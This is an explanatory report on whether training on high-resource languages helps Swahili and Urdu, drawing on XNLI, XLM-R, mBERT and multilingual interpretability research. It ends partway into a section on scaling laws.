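# Whether training on high-resource languages helps Swahili, Urdu and other low-resource languages

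## The question, the two languages and the test

Language models learn from large collections of text, most of it in English and a handful of other languages, but speakers of many more languages use them. Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in one language caused by training on another. For example, a model that learns from German examples to tell a complaint from a question may also learn to do so in Swahili, with few or no Swahili examples. Training on one language can also make a model worse in another, which is called interference.

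The source language is the language of the training material or of the examples in a prompt, and the target language is the language of the test. Any claim that a source language helped a target language depends on a comparison. If a model gets 70% of a set of Swahili questions right, that score alone doesn't show that English helped, since the model may have learned everything it needed from Swahili text. One can compare the model with one trained on the same Swahili text and no English, or with one trained on extra Swahili in place of the English. The second comparison sets a much higher standard, but it is often impossible because there isn't that much Swahili online.

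A clinic in Tanzania that wants software to sort patients' Swahili text messages into urgent and routine could use English at three points in the process.

- **Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model works through raw text and learns to predict missing or next words. If most of that text is English, the model learns its Swahili alongside English, in the same set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model).
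- **Fine-tuning** is further training on labelled examples of a task. The clinic may have no Swahili messages that a nurse has marked as urgent or routine. A hospital in London may have thousands in English, and the clinic can train on those.
- **In-context learning** needs no further training. The clinic puts a few marked English messages in the prompt, ahead of the Swahili one, and the model does the task from those examples while its parameters stay as they were.

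The answer can differ between the three even for the same two languages. English text in pretraining competes with Swahili for the model's capacity. English examples in a prompt do not, but they cannot teach the model a Swahili word that was not in its training data.

Researchers measure text in tokens, the units a model reads, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, and it tends to split low-resource languages into more and smaller pieces than high-resource ones.

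### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Researchers do not use the term consistently. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, reviewed 150 papers that used the term and found limited consensus on what qualifies. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted 1,073 languages that researchers had labelled low-resource or something similar, and these ranged from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, calls the usual definition "somewhat arbitrary" because someone may create new resources at any time.

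The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to the resources available for it. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for each. The rank correlation between that score and the number of speakers was 0.456, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their speaker numbers would suggest. Malay, with about 250 million speakers, scores only 24, partly because researchers file most of the relevant material under Indonesian.

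Most later work starts from the classification by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed about 2,500 languages on two scales, unlabelled text (measured by Wikipedia pages) and labelled datasets (measured by entries in two large catalogues), and found six clusters, numbered 0 to 5. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers in total. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and almost no resources of either kind. Swahili is in class 2, for languages with a small set of labelled data and a research community supporting them. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), summarising the scheme in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, note that Urdu is in class 3, for languages with a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data.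 Hindi is in class 4.

The scheme is six years old, and Wikipedia is a narrow measure of how much text a language has. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for adjusting the classes by each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Still, the order of the classes has held up. Massoud and Ahmadi compared every pair of languages from different classes, using the 1,882 languages that appear in both schemes, and found that the language in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time. However, the classes explain only 61% of the variation in scores, so they are better for ranking languages roughly than for measuring the gap between two of them.

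### Swahili and Urdu

The table compares the two languages with English and Hindi. The token counts come from the appendix to *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. The 2025 speaker totals for English and Hindi come from *The most spoken languages worldwide* (Wanyoike, 2026). All four speaker totals include second-language speakers.

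| | Swahili | Urdu | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Bantu | Indo-Aryan | Indo-Aryan | Germanic |
| Script | Latin | Perso-Arabic | Devanagari | Latin |
| Speakers | about 97 million | 246 million | 609 million | 1.52 billion |
| Class in Joshi and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens in XLM-R's training text | 275 million | 730 million | 1,715 million | 55,608 million |

The corpus has about 200 English tokens for every Swahili token and about 76 for every Urdu token. The gap on the web is wider, because the researchers used one snapshot of Common Crawl for English and twelve for each of the other languages. The same appendix lists 505 million tokens of Icelandic, nearly twice as many as for Swahili, though fewer than half a million people speak Icelandic.

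These counts also show how much a threshold depends on the text collection it is based on. *BYOL* (2026), a method for adding languages to existing models, calls a language low-resource if a newer web collection holds between 5 million and 2 billion words of it, and high-resource if it holds more than 100 billion. Taking tokens as a rough stand-in for words, Swahili and Urdu would both count as low-resource on the XLM-R figures, but English would not count as high-resource.

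Estimates of each language's share of the web vary even more. W3Techs' *Percentages of websites using various content languages broken down by web servers* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites with a known language in September 2026, and the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) also gives it nearly half of all web addresses. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, gives English only 20% of web pages. It gives Urdu 0.83% of pages, and 0.20% on the million most visited sites, although about 3% of the world's people speak the language. The World Economic Forum's *Is the Internet killing off the world's languages?* (2015) put Swahili at under 0.1% of the ten million most popular websites. It put Hindi at under 0.1% too, which is hard to reconcile with OBDILCI's figure of 3.77% of pages. Growth may explain some of the difference, and method surely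 explains some. These percentages are too unreliable to build on, and token counts from an actual training collection are a better guide to what a model had to learn from.

Swahili is the main common language of East Africa. Only about 5 million of its speakers have it as a first language, which may partly explain why counts differ so much (Joshi and colleagues listed 18 million speakers). It uses the Latin alphabet and, like English, normally puts the verb between subject and object, but it forms words very differently. A Swahili verb carries markers for its subject, its tense and sometimes its object, and nouns fall into many classes with which other words must agree. Swahili also has no high-resource relative whose data could help a model learn it. The only other Bantu language in the XLM-R collection is Xhosa, with 13 million tokens.

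Urdu has a better-resourced relative, Hindi. The two are standard forms of one spoken language, and their speakers largely understand each other, although formal Urdu draws its vocabulary from Persian and Arabic and formal Hindi draws on Sanskrit. But they use different scripts, so someone who reads only one script cannot read the other language, and a language model has only the written text to learn from. (People also type Urdu in Latin letters, and the XLM-R collection has a further 85 million tokens of that.) Swahili shares an alphabet with English but has no well-resourced relative, which makes Swahili and Urdu a useful contrast, though an imperfect one because Urdu also has more than twice as much text.

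### The XNLI test

Much of the evidence on transfer to Swahili and Urdu comes from a single test, *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which was designed to measure whether a model trained in one language can understand sentences in another. Its task is natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither.

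The researchers took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone calls, government documents, travel writing and a novel, to use as premises. Paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, which made 7,500 pairs. Four more workers then labelled each pair, and the researchers used the majority label. Professional translators put the sentences into 14 other languages, working on premises and hypotheses separately so that neither would influence the translation of the other. The researchers reused the English labels for the translations. The full set has 112,500 pairs in 15 languages: English, Swahili, Urdu, Hindi, Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese.

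One Swahili item, from the telephone source, has the premise *Ni silaha ya plastiki ya moja kwa moja inayopiga risasi*, roughly "It is an automatic plastic weapon that fires bullets". The hypothesis is *Inadumu zaidi kuliko silaha ya chuma*, "It lasts longer than a metal weapon". The right answer is "neither", because the premise leaves open how long the weapon lasts. The item also shows that Swahili can express a whole clause in one word, as *inadumu* means "it lasts".

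*Nearest Neighbour Few-Shot Learning for Cross-lingual Classification* (2021) reports that each language has 2,490 development pairs and 5,010 test pairs, with the three labels equally common. Random guessing is therefore right a third of the time. A trained model can do better than that without comparing the two sentences, because the workers left clues in their wording. "No", "not" and "never" often mark a contradiction, and so do their translations in the other languages. On the older English collection that XNLI extends, a classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair reached 53%, so a Swahili score in the low fifties is weak evidence of understanding. Small differences between scores also need care, because with 5,010 test pairs, the choice of pairs alone gives a score near 60% a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

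Copying the labels is valid only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. The researchers checked this in French, where two bilingual annotators recovered the original label 83% of the time, compared with 85% in English. They reported no check for Swahili or Urdu, and later work found important translation errors.

The XNLI team included Swahili and Urdu specifically as lower-resource languages. This gave researchers thousands of professionally translated test items in two such languages, directly comparable with English. The XLM-R paper defines its low-resource result as the average of its Swahili and Urdu scores. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) trains a separate model on each of the 15 languages to find which high-resource languages help Swahili and Urdu most. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) still calls the test a canonical benchmark and extends it to Burmese.

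Swahili and Urdu are convenient to study but not very representative of low-resource languages. Each has hundreds of millions of tokens, while nearly three quarters of the languages that Massoud and Ahmadi assessed scored below 10 out of 100. Joshi and colleagues expected pretraining to leave class 0 languages further behind because they have no raw text to train on. Results for Swahili and Urdu probably overstate how much transfer can help languages with so little data.

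### Three ways to use English examples

Zero-shot transfer means testing a model on a task in a language for which it had no labelled examples of that task. On XNLI, the usual procedure is to fine-tune on about 393,000 labelled English pairs from the older collection and then test in Swahili. Researchers commonly use the development items in the target language to choose between versions of a model, which the XLM-R team concede is not fully zero-shot.

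The alternatives use machine translation. In **translate-train**, developers translate the English training pairs into Swahili and fine-tune the model on the result. Fine-tuning one model on the pooled translations into all the languages is called **translate-train-all**. In **translate-test**, developers train the model in English only and translate each Swahili test item into English before giving it to the model. Translate-train requires one large translation job in advance, whereas translate-test adds a translation step every time someone uses the system. Both depend on translation quality.

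Conneau and colleagues tried all but the pooled version in 2018, with small neural networks that predate models like XLM-R. Their best system scored 73.7% in English:

| Accuracy in 2018 | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Translate-train | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| Translate-test | 61.8% | 59.3% |

Swahili and Urdu scored lowest of the 15 languages under every method. Translate-test scored highest for both, beating zero-shot transfer by about six points in Swahili and by less than one in Urdu, which is too little to mean much. The six-point gap is partly due to a difference in data. The zero-shot system learned to match Swahili sentences to English ones from 42,000 translated sentences (64,000 for Urdu), compared with more than 500,000 for each of the other languages. The translation systems, which were Facebook's own, had learned from far more.

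## How one model comes to share meaning between languages

mBERT, which Google released later in 2018, was trained without translated sentence pairs, unlike the zero-shot system from earlier that year. Its training text was Wikipedia in 104 languages, with nothing to mark which sentences meant the same thing. Yet after fine-tuning on English examples alone, it scored 58.3% on XNLI in Urdu (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019, *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*), about the same as the earlier system.

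### Why unpaired text might be enough

A model like mBERT begins with a table that gives every token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors of a sentence pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every vector based on the others. The model uses the top layer's output to predict hidden tokens. The vectors at any layer are the model's representation of the sentence. When an English sentence and its Swahili translation have similar representations, a classifier trained on the English representations can also work on the Swahili ones.

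Suppose a partly trained model must predict the hidden last word of *Muuguzi alimpa mtoto dawa* ("The nurse gave the child medicine"). The model has no separate Swahili layers, so training has to adjust the same parameters that predict "medicine" in English. If a change improves Swahili predictions but worsens English ones, the added English error offsets the gain. Training can often reduce the total error more easily by reusing what the layers already do for English, such as working out who gave what to whom. For that to work, the Swahili words need vectors that the layers process in much the same way as those of their English counterparts.

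Sharing meaning between two languages depends on words occurring in similar patterns in both. People write about much the same world in Swahili and English, so words for nurses occur near words for medicine and children in both languages. A model therefore predicts text better when its vector for *dawa*, the Swahili word for medicine, is close to its vector for "medicine" than when it is close to its vector for "bicycle".

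Some tokens are also identical in the two languages, such as numbers, web addresses and names like Nairobi, and each has a single vector. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) suggested that because these vectors have to suit both languages, they bring the vectors of the words around them into alignment, and the effect spreads to other words. They didn't think shared vocabulary could fully explain how mBERT works across languages, and concluded that it must also be learning something deeper.

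### Removing the shared tokens

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested the anchor idea by removing the anchors. They shifted the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting text, which they called Fake-English, has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. They pretrained models on two languages at a time, pairing either English or Fake-English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They fine-tuned each model on XNLI's English training examples (re-encoded for the Fake-English models) and tested it in the other language.

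| XNLI accuracy | Paired with English | Paired with Fake-English | Fake-English, word order scrambled in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

Removing every shared token lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on this test. Spanish is the most informative case because Hindi and Russian share few tokens with English to begin with. On a second task, finding names in text, only the Russian score fell by a statistically significant amount.

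Structure mattered far more. Scrambling the word order during pretraining lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points. When the researchers replaced the Spanish, Hindi or Russian text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%, barely above guessing. A model that learns from scrambled text probably understands each language less well on its own, so not all of the drop from scrambling is lost transfer.

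The model's depth also mattered. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, a one-layer model scored 21.6 points lower in Russian than in Fake-English, while a 24-layer model scored only 11.3 points lower. This fits the idea that the languages converge gradually as text moves through the shared layers.

K and colleagues use "structure" to mean everything about a language that doesn't depend on its script, so their experiment shows that structure matters, but not which parts of it. The sharing between languages was also incomplete. Accuracy was 57.9% when the premise was in Fake-English and the hypothesis in Spanish, compared with 70.9% when both were in Spanish. If the two languages had interchangeable representations, mixing them should have lowered accuracy very little.

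### Keeping an English body

Even without shared tokens, those models learned both languages together. Artetxe and colleagues removed that condition too:

1. They pretrained a model on English only.
2. They froze its body and discarded its English word vectors. Using unlabelled text in a second language, they then learned a new set of vectors for that language's tokens.
3. They put the English vectors back and fine-tuned the body on labelled English examples.
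4. They swapped in the second language's vectors and tested the model in that language.

Training on Swahili or Urdu text never changed the body, which was built for English. It could lower the error only by giving words such as *dawa* new vectors that this body could process well.

| XNLI accuracy | Average of 15 languages | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| English body with new vectors | 70.0% | 62.5% | 60.2% |
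| One model pretrained on all 15 languages | 69.0% | 55.6% | 62.2% |

The first row includes two refinements: separate vectors for word position in each language, and random noise during fine-tuning to make the body less sensitive to the swap. Without them the average was 67.8%. The strongest comparison is with models pretrained jointly on English and one other language, which averaged 71.1%. Learning the languages together was therefore worth about one point. (The joint model in the table had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for all 15 languages. Doubling that raised its average to 70.5%.)

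The Swahili figure slightly overstates how well the method works. Training sometimes failed for Swahili, Greek and Thai, so the researchers ran it three times for those languages and kept the best model. XNLI may also be too easy a test of shared understanding, since a model can get some answers right by matching words. On a harder task, marking the answer to a question in a passage, the same Hindi vectors that gave 62.5% on XNLI scored only 21.5 out of 100. Turkish showed a similar drop. Adding small trainable modules to the frozen body raised the average on that task to 66.8, close to the 67.0 of the joint bilingual models.

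Later papers found further limits to this result. *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021) confirms that a frozen English body can serve other languages, but reports that updating all the parameters worked better. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that the method fails when the starting model is XLM-R, which is already multilingual. In every experiment, XLM-R with new vectors learned from a random start did much worse than unmodified XLM-R. One likely reason is that XLM-R keeps different languages, or at least different scripts, in different regions of its vector space, and the new vectors don't end up in the right region.

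Shared tokens and joint training both help somewhat, but neither is necessary. A model can use much of what it learns from English text in another language, provided it has enough text in that language to connect the words to meanings it has already learned.

### What happens inside larger models

These experiments used models with roughly a hundred million parameters. Later research has looked for the same sharing in much larger models by examining their processing between input and output.

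In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They gave it short prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese. The model normally turns only the last layer's vector into a prediction, but they applied this step at every layer to see which word each intermediate vector was closest to. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no sensible word appeared in the first 40. The leading candidate was the English word "flower" from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word replaced it only in the last ten layers.

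Wendler and colleagues describe the model's middle layers as a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages because English dominated the training data. They prefer this reading to the stronger claim that the model translates its input into English, processes it, and translates the result back. In the middle layers, most of each vector points in directions that have little to do with choosing any output word, so the vector cannot simply represent an English word.

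In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable idea each. They traced which features influenced which others when the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Separate features responded to the language of the prompt and steered the answer towards "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

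The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "opposite" and inserting features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although the inserted features had to be six times their normal strength. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked across languages. English still had a privileged position, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages.

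The team tested how general this was by comparing the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

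Neither study provides much evidence about low-resource languages. The circuit tracing covered three languages with abundant text and gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Wendler and colleagues tested Chinese, French, German and Russian. German made up 0.17% of Llama-2's training text, but that was 3.4 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount of Swahili in XLM-R's training text.

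In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. They again found highly similar features across languages, with separate mechanisms for producing each language, so the Claude result is less likely to be a quirk of one commercial model.

Finding shared representations doesn't prove that they improve the output. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) offers some evidence that they do, at least in translation systems. Training on two languages together improved translation more when their representations were more similar. Stap then added a term to the training objective that rewarded similar representations for sentences with the same meaning, and translation from low-resource languages improved substantially.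 However, translation systems learn from paired sentences, an advantage that most language models lack.

### Skills cross more easily than facts

Suppose the Tanzanian clinic's software has learned from English examples to recognise an urgent message. This skill draws on patterns that recur in thousands of sentences. But the model may have seen a fact, such as which hospital in Mwanza has a burns unit, in only a handful of sentences, all in one language. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) similarly distinguishes linguistic ability and reasoning, which rely on generalisation, from factual recall, which depends on specific text in the training data.

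Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic*, a test of whether models transfer facts between languages. They wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. For example, of the 12 Wikipedias, only the German one had an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's film roles into German. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

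Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models overall, answered correctly in both the original and target languages in 41.6% of cases. When it got a question right in the original language, it also got it right in the target language 65.0% of the time. For Olmo 2 7B, a small open model, the second figure was 17.2%.

The results varied widely by language pair. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, every German fact it could recall in German transferred to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of Portuguese facts transferred to Japanese. Hindi was the tested language closest to Urdu. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

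In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models answered more questions in the original language, but the share that transferred to other languages levelled off at around 14 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is rare in that language's training text, which will sometimes be wrong.

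In a further experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in both languages 34.5% of the time when it had only the question, 41.4% when the prompt also named the language in which the fact was known, and 94.3% when the prompt included the relevant passage in its original language. The model could understand a German passage and answer a question about it in Hindi, but it often couldn't retrieve a fact it had learned in German when the question came in Hindi.

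More recent models show the same strength with supplied text. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. Only the non-English article contained the answer. Closed models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or the other language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English. When the articles conflicted, the models tended to follow the one in the question's language.

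None of these tests includes Swahili, but *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) covers it. The researchers asked 14 models, in 13 languages, which country a city, politician, artist or festival belonged to. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language associated with the right country (Swahili for Kenya, say) and 9.9% otherwise. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the error rates were 4.6% and 25.8%. Swahili did better than most of the other low-resource languages, which the researchers credit to its Latin script.

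These gaps probably overstate how much knowledge the model can use in only one language. A model that answered "Kenya" to every question in Swahili would get all the questions about Kenyan facts right without knowing any of those facts.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) addressed such guessing in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian, whose script is close to Urdu's. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 chosen facts, so that a correct answer about those facts in Persian would have to come from English or from a guess. To make guessing harder, they offered plausible wrong answers, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian poet's birthplace.

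A large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer. Facts about people and places in the Persian-speaking world hardly transferred at all, and the English text mentioned these subjects orders of magnitude less often than world-famous ones. Facts about frequently mentioned subjects transferred moderately well. The model had only 572 million parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models. But if the pattern holds, English text is least useful for the local facts that Swahili and Urdu speakers are especially likely to ask about, and a model will need to learn those from Swahili and Urdu text.

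Some of the barrier seems to come from how models are trained. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models in English on facts about 200 invented authors, so the models could not have seen these facts in earlier training. The models answered best in English. Fine-tuning on text that mixed several languages narrowed such gaps, even when the text was unrelated to the test questions, and it also helped languages not in the mixture.

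*PolyFact* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 to give consistent answers across seven languages improved its recall of facts in 15 of the 17 languages tested. Ten of the 17 were not used in that training, and they gained on average 70% as much as the seven that were. Persian improved, but Swahili and Urdu were not tested. Training on the same facts in each language separately did not have this effect, and its largest improvement was in English.

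## Pretraining: what other languages add and what the language's own text adds

Comparing a multilingual model with one trained only on the target language's text can show what other languages add in pretraining. Conneau and colleagues did this for seven languages while developing XLM-R, and theirs is the most direct comparison for Swahili and Urdu.

### One language against seven

The seven languages were English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. For each one, the researchers pretrained one model on that language's Wikipedia and another on its web text. They also pretrained two models on all seven languages together, one on Wikipedia and one on web text. Every model had the same 12-layer design, but the seven-language models had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and the others had 40,000.

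They then tested the models on XNLI. The seven-language models learned the task from either the English examples alone or versions of them in all seven languages. A model pretrained only on Swahili can't learn much from English examples, so the single-language models presumably learned from machine translations into their own language.

| XNLI accuracy | Swahili | Urdu | English |
|---|---|---|---|
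| Wikipedia: one language | 60.1% | 57.3% | 84.5% |
| Wikipedia: seven languages, English examples | 60.8% | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| Wikipedia: seven languages, examples in all seven | 68.7% | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| Web text: one language | 70.8% | 65.1% | 86.7% |
| Web text: seven languages, English examples | 71.2% | 66.9% | 85.7% |
| Web text: seven languages, examples in all seven | 75.7% | 71.5% | 87.2% |

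When pretrained on web text and then trained on only English examples of the task, the seven-language model scored 0.4 points higher in Swahili than the Swahili-only model and 1.8 points higher in Urdu than the Urdu-only model. The Swahili difference is well within the test's sampling error, and the Urdu difference is barely outside it. If the result carried over to the Tanzanian clinic, a model pretrained on both English and Swahili could learn from the London hospital's English messages and do about as well as a Swahili-only model trained on translations of them.

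Fine-tuning on examples in all seven languages raised the scores much further, to 4.9 points above the single-language model in Swahili and 6.4 in Urdu. Some of that gain must come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, because the fine-tuning used seven versions of every example. The comparison doesn't include a seven-language model fine-tuned only on Swahili examples, which would separate the two effects.

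Only English had the same labelled examples in the first two conditions, so its drop in score is the clearest measure of interference. Sharing the model with six other languages lowered the English score by 1.0 point with web text and 2.2 points with Wikipedia. With web text, using labelled examples in all seven languages more than made up for the drop.

The effect of a language's own text is clearest in the single-language models, where nothing else could have helped. Moving from Wikipedia to web text raised Swahili by 10.7 points and Urdu by 7.8, but English by only 2.2, since English Wikipedia is already large. Adding six other languages to the Wikipedia text, with English examples, raised Swahili by only 0.7 points. For Urdu it was worth 5.0. (Urdu is distantly related to four of the other six languages and Swahili to none, which may explain the difference, but two languages are too few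 to tell.)

Conneau and colleagues concluded that the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias were too small for pretraining. Models pretrained on them did about as well as models with no pretraining. In the researchers' experience, a model of this kind usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text. Their web collection has more than that for Swahili (1.6 gigabytes) and Urdu (5.7 gigabytes), but not for many other languages, such as Xhosa and Oromo (0.1 gigabytes each).

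### What XLM-R's best-known gains measure

The figures people quote most often from this research compare XLM-R with an earlier model, XLM-100. After fine-tuning on English examples, XLM-R scored 73.9% in Swahili and 73.8% in Urdu, 15.7 and 11.4 points higher than XLM-100. Both models learned 100 languages, so the number of languages that could help Swahili hardly changed. The gains therefore don't show how much low-resource languages benefit from high-resource ones.

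XLM-100 and XLM-R differ in several other ways. XLM-100 was trained on Wikipedia and XLM-R on web text, which gave low-resource languages about a hundred times as much text on average. XLM-R also has 24 layers instead of 16 and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens instead of 200,000, and it was trained for longer on larger batches. The models are almost the same size, with 570 million parameters in XLM-100 and 550 million in XLM-R.

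A smaller version of XLM-R helps to separate these changes. It has 270 million parameters, fewer than half as many as XLM-100, yet it scored 8.3 points higher in Swahili and 5.9 higher in Urdu. More than half of each gain therefore did not require a larger model. Some of it came from better training. The earlier models were trained only until their predictions on held-out text stopped improving, but Conneau and colleagues found that performance on tasks kept rising after that point. Training for longer, with their own implementation, raised the earlier method's average on XNLI from 71.3% to more than 75%. Much of the rest probably comes from the additional Swahili and Urdu text, given how much that text improved the single-language models.

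### The curse of multilinguality

All the languages in a model share its parameters. Conneau and colleagues pretrained models of the same size on Wikipedia in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond that, performance fell in every language, and the average on XNLI dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this the curse of multilinguality.

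They attribute this to two opposing effects. Each new language adds text that may help related languages, but it also leaves less of the model's capacity for the languages already included. The first few additions help more than they harm. Later additions contribute less that is new to Swahili but take up about as much capacity as the earlier ones.

If limited capacity is the problem, making the model larger should help. The researchers widened the model as they added languages, from vectors of 768 numbers for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one. The 100-language model improved but still lagged behind, which the researchers attributed to vocabulary size, because every model had 150,000 tokens regardless of how many languages it covered.

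### Dividing training time between languages

A developer must also decide how often the model sees each language. If it draws text in proportion to what is available, it will rarely see any Swahili. XLM-R uses a common compromise:

p ∝ q^α

Here q is a language's share of the text collection, p is its share of training, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The shares p are rescaled to add up to one. When α is 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the collection, and when α is 0, every language gets an equal share of training.

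In XLM-R's collection, the ratio of English to Swahili tokens is 202 to 1. The rule works on sentences, but tokens are close enough to show the effect:

- With α = 1, the model sees 202 English tokens for every Swahili one.
- With α = 0.3, it sees 202^0.3, or about 4.9.

For Urdu, the same change takes the ratio from 76 to 1 down to about 3.7 to 1.

The extra Swahili is repeated text. At α = 0.3, the model is trained on each Swahili sentence about 41 times as often as each English one, and it learns less from each repetition. The repetition also leaves less training time for English. In tests on a 100-language model, higher values of α improved results in English and French and worsened them in Swahili and Urdu, while lower values did the reverse. Conneau and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall result. Since no single value was best for both groups, the choice was as much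 about how to weigh some languages against others as it was a technical one.

### How much text another language is worth

XNLI accuracy is an awkward measure of what other languages contribute to pretraining, because it reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured the contribution in tokens. They pretrained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages and tested how well each predicted unseen text in a single target language.

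The researchers first trained models on the target language alone, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens where that much text existed. For each language, they fitted a curve relating the amount of text to how well the model predicted the language. Then they trained models on the same text plus text from ten other languages, and used the curve to estimate how much target-language text alone would have given the same performance. They kept the target language's tokeniser the same throughout, so the results could not be due to multilingual models splitting its words less well.

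The languages that benefited most had 1 million tokens of text, about as much as ten novels. For these languages, adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages improved the largest models as much as 33% more text in the target language would have, compared with 22% for ten dissimilar languages. At best, 100 million tokens of related languages replaced about 330,000 tokens of the language itself, or roughly 300 for one. That is still useful where text is very hard to find, because the related text already exists. With a billion tokens from similar languages, the gain fell to about 20%.

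The benefit disappeared as the target language's own text grew. When the target language had 10 million tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages made prediction worse in all but the largest models. At 100 million and above, it made prediction worse in every model. For languages with a billion tokens of their own, it hurt the largest models as much as removing 63% of that text, and the smallest as much as removing 88%. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones when the target language had this much text, but helped more when it had little.

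Chang and colleagues had about 50 million tokens of Swahili and 143 million of Urdu. Taken at face value, their results suggest that adding a large amount of foreign text would help Swahili little and would harm Urdu. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment on seven languages, in which Urdu had five times as much text and did not do worse.

Model size is the most likely reason. The largest models that Chang and colleagues trained with other languages had 45 million parameters, fewer than half as many as a standard 12-layer model of 2018. Among the models they trained, larger ones gained more from other languages and lost less, so the point at which other languages start to hurt should come later in models of practical size. The two tests also measure different things. Predicting Urdu text depends on Urdu spelling, vocabulary and idiom, for which French is of little use, whereas judging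 whether one sentence follows from another draws on skills that carry over more easily.

### Scaling laws for many languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of measurement to models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 774 training runs. It fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its size and the amount of text it learns from.

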